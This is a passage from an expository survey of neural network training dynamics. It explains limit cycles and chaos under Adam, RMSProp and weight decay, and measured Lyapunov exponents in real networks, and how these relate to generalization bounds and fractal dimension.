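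How common such motion is depends on the shape of the loss and its alignment with the weights. Rotating the loss about its minimum makes no difference to gradient descent, which treats each eigenvector of the Hessian separately, but it matters for RMSProp, which rescales each weight separately. At about 18 times the limit, Loh and colleagues tried 111,600 orientations of the three-weight loss from one starting state. About 92.5% of the runs ended on a two-cycle, 5.4% on closed curves or tori, and 2.1% looked chaotic. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the orientations weren't evenly spread and a single start can miss coexisting attractors.

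### Adam

Adam combines the two kinds of memory. It keeps an average m of the gradient as well as an average v of its square:

m_next = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v_next = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w_next = w − ηm_next / (√v_next + ε)

Standard versions also multiply m and v by factors that correct for their starting at zero. These factors approach 1 during training, so they don't affect which attractors exist. Setting β₁ = 0 gives RMSProp.

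For one weight on a parabola, the optimizers compare as follows, with β = 0.9 for heavy ball, β₁ = 0.9 for Adam and ε = 10⁻⁸:

| Optimizer | Minimum is stable for η below | Value at λ = 1 | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | 2/λ | 2 | diverges |
| heavy ball | 2(1 + β)/λ | 3.8 | diverges |
| RMSProp | 2ε/λ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | stays near the minimum |
| Adam | 2ε(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)λ) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | stays bounded |

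Dereich, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam*, proved the "stays bounded" entry for every step size, as long as β₁² is below β₂. Their theorem also covers mini-batches of bounded data, but it assumes that the loss is a sum of parabolas, one for each weight, so it doesn't cover rotated losses like the one in the three-weight example.

Adam's two-cycles follow from the same argument as RMSProp's. If the gradient alternates in sign with constant size, the averaging reduces it by a factor of (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), and with ε = 0 the weight alternates between

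±(η/2)(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)

For β₁ = 0 this is ±η/2, which matches the cycle between 0.005 and −0.005 that *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (2018) reported at η = 0.01. In *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer* (2022), Bock and Weiß found the formula for general β₁ by computer algebra and showed that the cycle persists for small ε, except at one curvature for each setting.

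Whether the cycle attracts depends only on β₁ and β₂, not on the step size or the curvature. In the calculations, it attracts when both are near 0 and repels when both are near 1, as in the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999. A run with η = 0.5, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.5 started 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the minimum and still ended alternating between 0.167 and −0.167.

At the usual settings the two-cycle is unstable, but Adam can still fail to converge because the minimum can be unstable too. With curvature 10 and ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the square root, the minimum is stable only for η below 0.00038. At η = 0.001, Bock and Weiß saw the weight repeatedly return to 0 and leave it again, in a motion with a period longer than two. In another experiment, with β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, a two-cycle appeared at η = 0.6, exactly the value given by the formula for the stability limit, and gave way to irregular motion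 at about 0.7.

Loh and colleagues tracked one of RMSProp's pairs of closed curves while raising β₁ from zero, which turns RMSProp into Adam. The curves shrank as β₁ grew and collapsed onto a two-cycle at β₁ of about 0.2155. More momentum simplified the motion here, but it doesn't always. In a survey of 35,295 combinations of η and β₁ on the same loss, again with one starting state each, about 53% of the runs looked chaotic, 22% ended on closed curves or tori, 6% on a two-cycle and 19% at the minimum.

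With mini-batches, Adam can fail to settle for a simpler reason, which is that different examples have different best weights. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2024) proves that in this case Adam's weights can't converge in mean square to any point, even a random one, unless η² divided by the batch size goes to zero. For networks with smooth activation functions, the condition on the data is instead that the lowest achievable loss is above zero, so the theorem doesn't apply if some weights fit every example. Weights that don't converge in this sense may still only jitter slightly, since the paper also cites a result that Adam spends almost all of its time near points of zero gradient as η goes to zero.

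On a parabola, only the optimizer's memory can bring a run to the stability limit, but in a network the curvature can change too. The limit applies to the sharpness after rescaling each weight by its current denominator. For Adam it is 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with thirteen full-batch optimizers and compared the rescaled sharpness with each optimizer's limit. The typical ratio of sharpness to limit was 0.95 for heavy ball and 0.96 for Adam. For gradient descent it ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 and rose with the step size, and for AdaGrad, which sums all past squared gradients, it reached 21. The limits are exact only if the Hessian and the denominators stay fixed, and Lee and Lee attribute the gaps largely to updates that don't line up with the sharpest direction.

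### Weight decay with normalization

Weight decay can also make training cycle when the optimizer has no memory, because of normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. If a layer's output is normalized, multiplying its incoming weights by a positive constant doesn't change that output, so the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector w and not on its length r.

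The gradient must be perpendicular to w, since moving along w leaves the loss unchanged. Its length is G/r, where G is the length it would have if r were 1. Suppose that weight decay removes a fraction γ of the weights at each step, where γ is the step size times the decay coefficient. By Pythagoras,

r²_next = (1 − γ)²r² + η²G²/r²

Weight decay shortens the weight vector and gradient steps lengthen it. Each step turns the vector's direction by an amount proportional to η/r², where η is the learning rate and r is the vector's length, so η/r² is the effective step size. By shrinking the weights, weight decay increases this step size, whereas in the earlier section it only made the weights drift along the zero-loss set.

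If G stays roughly constant, the length settles where the two effects cancel, at r² ≈ ηG/√(2γ). The direction then turns by about √(2γ) radians per step, whatever G is. With η = 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, the turn is 0.01 radians per step, and deviations of r² from its balance fade over about 5,000 steps. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves that an exact version of the balance holds for averages over a stationary state, even when the network has other trainable weights. Itin also reports that Sadrtdinov and colleagues predicted the stationary length from the measured strength of the gradient noise, accurately over much of the range of settings they tried.

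The equilibrium account holds only if G stays away from zero. If the network fits its data, the gradient fades and nothing opposes the decay. The vector shortens and the effective step size η/r² rises exponentially until it passes the stability limit for the direction. The error in the direction then grows, G becomes large while r is small, and the term η²G²/r² sharply lengthens the vector. The effective step size drops and training converges again. Lobacheva and co-authors described this cycle in 2021 in networks with batch normalization, and presented it as a way to reconcile the equilibrium account with the view that weight decay eventually destabilizes training.

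A small model shows the jump. Let the loss be 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and a fixed target direction, so that G = |sin θ|. The direction is stable while r² is above roughly η/2. With γ = 0.01, a run that has decayed to r² = η/4 with an angle of 0.01 continues like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.09 | −0.28 | 0.51 | −0.23 | 0.003 |
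| r²/η | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The length doubles within six steps, during which the loss peaks at about 0.13. Weight decay then takes about 34 steps to bring r² back to η/2. By then the angle is so small that the instability takes many more steps to show, so r² falls well below the limit before the next jump.

This model has a balanced state, in which the angle alternates between θ and −θ with cos 2θ = 1 − γ and r² = η/(2cos θ). But each step multiplies a small deviation from it by √(1 + γ(1 − γ)), which is about 1.005 here, so nearby runs spiral away. With the loss sin²θ instead, this factor is exactly 1, and higher-order terms determine the outcome.

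Mini-batch noise favours the equilibrium because it keeps G from vanishing. If h is the sharpness at r = 1, the direction is stable when r² is above ηh/2. Comparing this with the balance r² ≈ ηG/√(2γ) gives a rough condition for a steady length:

G > h√(γ/2)

With γ = 0.00005 the right-hand side is 0.005h. The estimate treats G as constant, but it may explain why a network that still makes errors can stay at a steady length, while one that fits its data perfectly can cycle. Strong weight decay and large step sizes both raise γ, which makes cycling more likely.

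### The slingshot effect

Adam can raise its effective step size without weight decay or normalization. As the gradients shrink late in training, v shrinks too, and so does the denominator √v + ε. If the rescaled sharpness passes its limit, the weights change abruptly and the gradients jump, which raises v again and stabilizes training. In 2022 Thilak and colleagues saw training alternate repeatedly between stable and unstable phases very late in runs with adaptive optimizers, and called this pattern a "slingshot". The norm of the last layer's weights changed in step with the phases. In their runs without explicit regularization, grokking (the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples) happened almost only at the start of a slingshot.

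In the cycle with normalization and weight decay, the shrinking length of the weights causes the instability, whereas in a slingshot the optimizer's memory causes it and the length changes as a result.

*Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) analyses a case in which fading memory alone can produce a spike. Take the loss w^k/k with k an even number of at least 4, which has zero curvature at its minimum, and let ε be 0. The gradient w^(k−1) soon falls faster than √v can decay, so each step multiplies √v by about √β₂ and the effective step size by about 1/√β₂. The weight then shrinks by a constant factor ρ = β₂^(1/(2(k−2))) per step, and at this rate the growth in step size cancels the fall in curvature. Gradient descent would approach the minimum ever more slowly.

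Momentum decides whether the run stays on this path. In terms of displacements, the update multiplies the previous move by β₁/√β₂, and the path itself shrinks by ρ. Relative to the path, the product of the two multipliers for small deviations is therefore β₁/(√β₂·ρ²), and at least one deviation must grow if this is above 1. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) proves that, when β₂ isn't too small, the path attracts if

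β₁ < β₂^(k/(2(k−2)))

and that for β₁ somewhat above this value the path still exists but repels. A run then converges for a while before it escapes in a spike. For k = 4 the condition is simply β₁ < β₂, so the usual 0.9 and 0.999 are safe, while 0.9 and 0.89 are not. Because the usual settings are safe here, this mechanism alone doesn't explain slingshots in networks trained with them.

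## What has been measured in real networks, and does it matter for the trained model?

Nobody can work out the attractors of a network with thousands of weights the way Hofmann did for a single weight, so researchers train the same network many times and compare the runs. They measure how fast two runs separate, whether the weights stop changing, and how similar the trained networks are.

### Two runs that start almost together

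A group of physicists in Palma de Mallorca estimates Lyapunov exponents directly. They draw random starting weights and make a few copies. To every weight of each copy they add a random number between −ε and ε, usually with ε = 10⁻⁸. They then train the original and the copies with full-batch gradient descent. The distance d between two networks is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If the average distance between the copies and the original grows exponentially for τ steps, the exponent for that start is

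Λ = (1/τ) ln(d(τ)/d(0))

and the average of Λ over many random starts is the estimate for the network. A true Lyapunov exponent describes an infinitely small gap over infinitely many steps. This one describes a small gap over a few dozen.

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, applied the method to a network with ten hidden units and 83 weights. They trained it with cross-entropy loss on 120 flowers to classify irises into three species from four measurements.

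At a step size η of 0.01, the loss fell smoothly, and the distance between runs grew slowly and irregularly, not exponentially. Varying ε between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁴ made no qualitative difference. Danovski and colleagues attributed the growth in distance to cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the weights to become larger and so slowly separates the runs as they move outwards. They had first suspected that the weights were wandering at random along flat directions, but no weights travelled a long way and ended up near where they began, as such wandering would predict. When they perturbed the network after 4,000 steps instead of at the start, the distance mostly stayed level or shrank slowly, as expected near a set of solutions with many flat directions.

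At η = 1, the loss rose and fell on its way to nearly zero, and the gap between runs often grew exponentially at first. Over 500 starts, the mean exponent was about 0.33, or growth of about 39% per step, excluding the roughly one in ten starts whose curves fitted an exponential poorly or gave an exponent below 0.05. Late in training, the gap often oscillated with a short period, which looks more like a cycle than chaos.

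At η = 5, the loss alternated between phases in which it visited three narrow ranges in turn and phases of irregular motion. In one irregular phase, the loss showed significant exponential separation when measured from some moments but not from many others. This is the group's best candidate for lasting chaos, but the network classified little better than chance.

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) used a larger network, with 64 tanh units and 50,890 weights, trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images. At a learning rate of η = 10, the distance between runs started from nearly identical weights grew exponentially for roughly 30 steps and then levelled off. The mean exponent over 50 starts was about 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step of the growth phase. As η rose from 1 to 10, the share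 of starts with clear exponential growth went from almost none to almost all.

Training reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest steps at η ≈ 7.5, where nearly every start began to show exponential growth. The same pattern appeared with other activation functions, with a second hidden layer, with weight decay, in a small convolutional network, and on the iris and CIFAR-10 data (where the target was only 30% accuracy). The 2025 paper attributes the speed to chaos making the run explore more before it settles.

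Chaos isn't needed to explain why training is fastest near the step size where runs start to separate. For a quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the fastest step size is 2/1.01 ≈ 1.98, just below the stability limit of 2, because only long steps make quick progress in the flat direction. The fastest step size will often be close to the point where training becomes unstable, which is also where runs start to separate. The match is also loose in places. With sigmoid units, training stayed nearly as fast over a wide range of step sizes and slowed only above η ≈ 30. In a preliminary test on MNIST, Danovski and colleagues found exponential separation already at η = 1, where training was slow and smooth. The experiments show that an early burst of sensitivity can accompany fast learning, but they don't show that the sensitivity causes the speed.

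### Where the separated runs end up

A year later, the group returned to the MNIST network in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) and compressed each run into one number per epoch. They computed each epoch's squared distances to all the other epochs, then found the positions on a line that best preserve those distances. The resulting numbers gave almost the same exponents as the full weights. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because with Euclidean distances the procedure amounts to projecting the run onto the direction in which it varies most, and nearly any projection of an exponentially growing gap grows at the same rate.

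The compressed runs show more clearly when the separation stops. At η = 10, the gap typically levelled off after 20 to 30 epochs. The test accuracies of two runs became uncorrelated at about the same time, though the two estimates of that time agreed only roughly across starts (correlation 0.69).

For each of a range of step sizes, the 2026 paper compares one run with 25 copies perturbed by at most 10⁻⁸ per weight. Below η ≈ 7.5, the final values of the compressed runs were close together. Above it they spread widely, so a change in the eighth decimal place could determine the network's final weights. Each run still settled, which fits transient chaos and is evidence against a chaotic attractor at η = 10.

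The paper treats the settled values as local minima of the loss. The gaps between neighbouring values, divided by their mean, had the same distribution around ten different starts. But each settled value is an average of one number over the last 50 steps, and that average would also look steady if the weights kept oscillating about a centre. In the 2025 experiments, the sharpness was close to 2/η late in training at η = 7.5 and η = 10, which makes continued oscillation likely.

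### What a positive exponent can mean

The fitting procedure can indicate sensitivity where there is no chaos. For example, suppose two runs on the two-minimum loss (w² − 1)²/4 with η = 0.1 start at 10⁻⁸ and −10⁻⁸, on either side of the barrier's peak. The gap between them grows by 10% per step for about 190 steps, then levels off at 2 because the runs settle in opposite minima. The growth is almost perfectly exponential, and its exponent of 0.095 is above the cutoff of 0.05. But both runs converge, and the true Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22.

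Few random starts lie that close to a boundary between basins, so this can't explain why nearly every start of the MNIST network showed growth. But the exponent doesn't show what caused that growth. At η = 10, a gap doubles in one step if the curvature along it is 0.3, which is above the stability limit of 0.2, or if it is −0.1. In the first case the run overshoots, and in the second it is moving off a ridge, which happens at any step size.

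Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, separated these cases by computing the full Hessian at every step. That limited them to very small networks, which they trained on 16 × 16 pixel images from USPS (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). The curvature almost never exceeded 2/η, so nearly all the stretching came from negative curvature.

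They then removed the part of each update that lay along stretching directions. Training got stuck at much lower accuracy. Removing the parts along all directions of positive curvature did little harm. They concluded that networks trained by SGD can hardly learn without local chaos. But a direction of negative curvature separates nearby runs even under gradient flow, which can't have a chaotic attractor because the loss always falls. Removing updates along such a direction also removes the progress that the run would have made by descending it. The experiment shows that networks need to go down those slopes, which isn't the same as needing sensitivity. (The modified rule comes with a guarantee against exponential separation, but the formula behind it leaves out how the removed directions change with the weights.)

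Over longer stretches of training, Herrmann and colleagues found exponents that began positive and fell towards zero. Copies perturbed by a total of 0.1 at the start kept moving away from the original even after accuracy had stopped improving. The distance after t steps fitted √(αt² + βt), a steady drift combined with a random walk. It reached about 1 in their main experiment, compared with about 6.4 between two independently drawn networks at the start of training. Growth of this kind always gives a positive exponent over a finite time, even though it isn't exponential. If a gap grows in proportion to t, the estimate after 10,000 steps is ln(10,000)/10,000 ≈ 0.0009.

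The label "chaotic" is hardest to defend for the experiments in *On the weight dynamics of learning networks* (Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg, 2024). They trained a network with nine weights and biases thousands of times to predict 10x₁ − 2x₂² from x₁ and x₂, using a step size of 0.00003. They classed runs with a positive largest Lyapunov exponent as chaotic, which covered 33% of runs with ReLU units and 62% of runs with tanh units. At this step size, overshooting would require a curvature above 66,000. The exponents are rates per unit of gradient-flow time, and the 733,333 training steps add up to only 22 units, so an exponent of 0.1 would have enlarged a gap between two nearby runs ninefold over the whole of training.

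Still, Sharafi and colleagues could predict a run's final loss from such exponents measured during training. The worst ReLU runs, with losses above 100, had at least three positive exponents. Both hidden units had probably become inactive in those runs, since a network that always outputs the mean has a loss of 108, the variance of the target.

### A small transformer

Farid studied the end of training. He trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a single block of width 32. The task was to predict the next symbol in sequences from a fixed random process. Farid used full-batch gradient descent at 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4, and repeated the sweep with three random seeds. In each sweep, training succeeded at 48 of the 56 step sizes.

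None of the successful runs came to rest. To describe their motion, Farid took the last 400 losses, subtracted the slow trend, and computed the correlation between each deviation and the next. Strict alternation would give −1, and random deviations would give a value between about −0.14 and 0.

| Step size η | Correlation between successive deviations (median for each seed) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.05 | −0.99, −0.99 and −0.97 |
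| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above | −0.66 to −0.32 |

At small step sizes, the loss alternates almost perfectly, like a two-cycle, while it slowly falls. At larger step sizes, it moves irregularly but still tends somewhat to alternate. The one-weight model follows a similar order, starting with a two-cycle and then passing through alternating chaotic bands. Farid doesn't claim a full period-doubling cascade, because periods longer than two can't be detected in 400 steps while the loss is drifting.

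At least part of the irregularity comes from several directions oscillating at once, whereas the one-weight model has only one direction. Farid continued 26 of the runs and found between two and six Hessian eigenvalues above 2/η at every step, with the sharpest direction turning almost at right angles from one step to the next. Over two steps, the largest factor by which a small gap grew was between 0.9998 and 1.019. Even at 1.019, a gap takes about 74 steps to double, whereas in the MNIST network at η = 10 it doubled in a single step early in training. Farid describes the motion as neutral or weakly chaotic. The loss was still falling, so none of these runs had reached an attractor.

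### Steady loss, moving weights

The loss of a large network trained on mini-batches can also fall without the weights settling at a point where the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, starting with a step size of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. After each cut the loss fell and then levelled off, but the gradient stayed roughly the same size throughout, and the spread among the gradients of individual examples grew.

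Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for the nonzero gradient. Constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 also left it well above zero, so the step-size schedule wasn't responsible. The kink in ReLU units could also keep a gradient from vanishing. But the effect was even stronger in Transformer-XL, a language model without kinks, which they trained on Wikipedia text. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient did go to zero. This fits the theory of mini-batch sampling, in which the noise disappears only if the network can fit every example.

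Smaller step sizes led to larger gradients, the opposite of what happens around a minimum of fixed shape. Zhang and colleagues also found higher sharpness at smaller step sizes, and the same displacement gives a larger gradient in a sharper valley. In layers with normalization, the gradient also grows when the weights get shorter. Gradient size therefore isn't a reliable measure of how far a network is from rest.

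Their explanation is that the distribution of the weights converges although the weights don't. Take a run of T steps and pick one of its states at random. One update of the map replaces the first state in the list with a new one at the end and leaves the others, so it alters the distribution by at most 1/T. For large T the distribution is almost invariant. By the same reasoning, the average change in loss per step is

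(final loss − initial loss)/T

which goes to zero if the loss stays bounded. Zhang and colleagues prove their version without the usual limits on how fast the loss or its gradient can change.

The argument applies to any long run, whether the run wanders over an attractor or drifts steadily away. For a one-weight logistic classifier, the loss settles near zero while the weight grows like ln t, and no invariant measure exists. The theorem shows that a steady loss is compatible with a persistent gradient, but it doesn't determine how low the loss gets or show that ImageNet training reached a stationary state. The 300-epoch run, which made no clear progress after the first 50 epochs, is better evidence of a stationary state.

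### Different weights and different functions

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. In the network with two weights in series, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same function, and the loss is 0 at both points but rises to 1/2 on the straight line between them. In larger networks, swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged. The Lyapunov exponents of training are based on distances that don't account for these symmetries, so two networks that compute the same function can be counted as far apart.

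In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, perturbed the copy once, and finished training both on the same mini-batches. They then measured the distance between the two networks' weights, the similarity of their hidden layers' outputs, and the loss barrier. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends. They also recomputed the distance and the barrier after matching up the two networks' hidden units.

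Changing a single weight in a copy of a network early in training reliably sent the copy to a different minimum. This sensitivity faded quickly, and the same change made later had no such effect. Making networks wider or shallower, or increasing the step size more gradually at the start, reduced the sensitivity, but no combination removed it. Networks pre-trained on another task were far more stable, although further pre-training made some language models less stable.

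Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, so the exponential separation in the MNIST network at large step sizes isn't a general feature of training, although early sensitivity is.

The theory of Chandramoorthy and colleagues assumes that, for every input, the long-run average of the loss is the same from almost every start, even if the weights differ. The test accuracies of their four image classifiers settled into the same distribution. This supports the assumption only partly, because two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the images. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bhojanapalli and co-authors, who found that image classifiers with similar accuracy gave quite different predictions on individual images. Those comparisons used single trained networks rather than long-run averages, so the averages could still agree.

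In small networks, the quality of the result can depend on the starting weights. The final losses of the nine-parameter ReLU networks fell into three separate clusters, depending on where training began. Chandramoorthy and colleagues suggest that larger step sizes help, since a run that moves between basins loses its dependence on the starting point. In the two-minimum loss, this happens when η is above about 1.598, where the two wells join.

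### Lowering the step size and stopping

An attractor belongs to a particular update map, and lowering the step size changes that map. Training then continues from the current weights toward whichever attractor of the new map has those weights in its basin.

Sometimes the timing of a drop in step size makes no difference. If the step size for the two-minimum loss drops from 1.1 to 0.5 while the run is on the two-cycle around 1, the run converges to 1 from either point of the cycle. But at a step size of 2, the run is chaotic and crosses between the wells. If the step size then drops to 0.5, the run converges to 1 if the weight is positive at that moment and to −1 if it is negative, and nobody could predict that sign many steps ahead.

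With mini-batch noise, lowering the step size also shrinks the attractor. In the example with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the long-run variance of the weight from 0.053 to 0.005. The old fluctuations fade by 1% per step, and the loss drops over a few hundred steps before levelling off again. ResNet-101's loss on ImageNet followed the same pattern after each cut. But in a real network the sharpness can rise once the step size is lower, so the run doesn't necessarily settle into the middle of the region it already occupied.

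If training stops without a learning-rate cut, the final model is whatever state the run is in at that step. On the two-minimum loss at η = 2, a run that stops at a random step has about a one in eight chance of a loss below 0.01 and the same chance of a loss above 0.24, almost the height of the barrier. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this variation on ImageNet. The full-dataset loss, computed with the weights at the end of each epoch, was much less smooth than the average mini-batch loss during the epoch.

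Averaging the weights along the run can remove this luck. On the two-cycle at η = 1.1, the two weights have losses of 0.028 and 0.015, while the average of the weights has a loss of 0.0012. But at η = 2 the average weight is 0, the top of the barrier, where the loss is twice the run's average loss. Averaging works only if no barrier separates the states, which is why Kwok and colleagues use the barrier as a test of whether two networks can be merged.

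### Generalization without convergence

The generalization gap is the difference between a network's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Algorithmic stability is one classical way to bound it. If replacing one training example and retraining barely changes the loss on any input, the network can't depend much on the particular examples it saw, and the gap must be small. Earlier stability bounds for SGD depend on how far apart the runs with and without the replacement drift, and they get worse as training continues.

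Chandramoorthy and colleagues replace the final loss with its long-run average. Let β be the largest change in the average loss on any input when one of the n training examples changes. If the loss never exceeds L, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average test loss is at most the average training loss plus

β + 2(nβ + L)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The two runs may separate completely in weight space, as long as their average losses stay close.

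The bound is useful only if β is very small. With 50,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, it allows a gap of about 0.024 when β = 1/n. When β = 1/√n, or about 0.0045, it allows a gap of 2.7, which is larger than any possible loss. Stability guarantees a small gap but not a good network, since a network that ignores its training data has β = 0.

Chandramoorthy and colleagues connect β with the dynamics by showing that it is at most proportional to 1/(n(1 − λ)), where λ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the losses become independent of their earlier values. They couldn't compute λ for real networks, so they used the correlation between test losses at different times as a rough substitute.

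The idea was tested on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant step size of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128. Five versions of the data had between 0% and 50% of their labels replaced with wrong ones. For VGG16, the estimated β and the test error both rose with the share of wrong labels. For ResNet18, the size of the correlations ranked the five versions in the same order as the generalization gap, even though the gap was smaller at 50% wrong labels than at intermediate levels.

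This evidence is encouraging but limited. The bound needs an upper limit on β, and the experiments could give only a lower one. The five versions differ only in label quality, which might affect the correlations and the gap separately. The correlations also come from test losses, and anyone with a test set can measure the gap directly.

### Fractal dimension

Another set of bounds uses the shape of the region the weights visit. In 2020, Simsekli and co-authors linked generalization to the fractal dimension of the weights' trajectory. Under these bounds, trajectories that fill less space should have smaller generalization gaps, intuitively because a run confined to a low-dimensional set has fewer ways to fit the noise in its training data.

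*Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) dropped the earlier work's assumptions about the trajectory and gave a way to estimate its dimension. The method samples n points from the run and joins them into a tree of the shortest possible total length. If the points lie along a smooth curve, this length stays bounded as n grows. If they fill a square, it grows like √n. In general, for a dimension D of at least 1, it grows like n^(1 − 1/D), so the growth rate gives D. According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), lower estimates of D went with smaller generalization gaps in fully connected networks and in the convolutional network AlexNet, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The 2021 paper also found that adding a penalty on D during training improved performance. That is better evidence than a correlation,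 though the penalty may also alter training in other ways.

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) found in a statistical analysis that differences in hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, confound the correlations between fractal dimension and the generalization gap. If the step size affects both, they will be correlated across runs even if neither influences the other.

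In the toy problem with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, the dimension of the set that the weight visits in the long run depends strongly on the step size η. The dimension is 1 at η = 1/2 but only ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.63 at η = 2/3, where the set is a Cantor set. The variance of the weight rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the average training loss goes up as the dimension goes down. Comparing runs at different step sizes would therefore show a relationship between dimension and loss that the step size had produced. This doesn't contradict the bounds, which are about the generalization gap rather than the training loss.

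Tan and colleagues also found that the dimension fails to predict generalization for networks trained from poor starting weights. As networks got larger, the dimension fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent that test error can also show.
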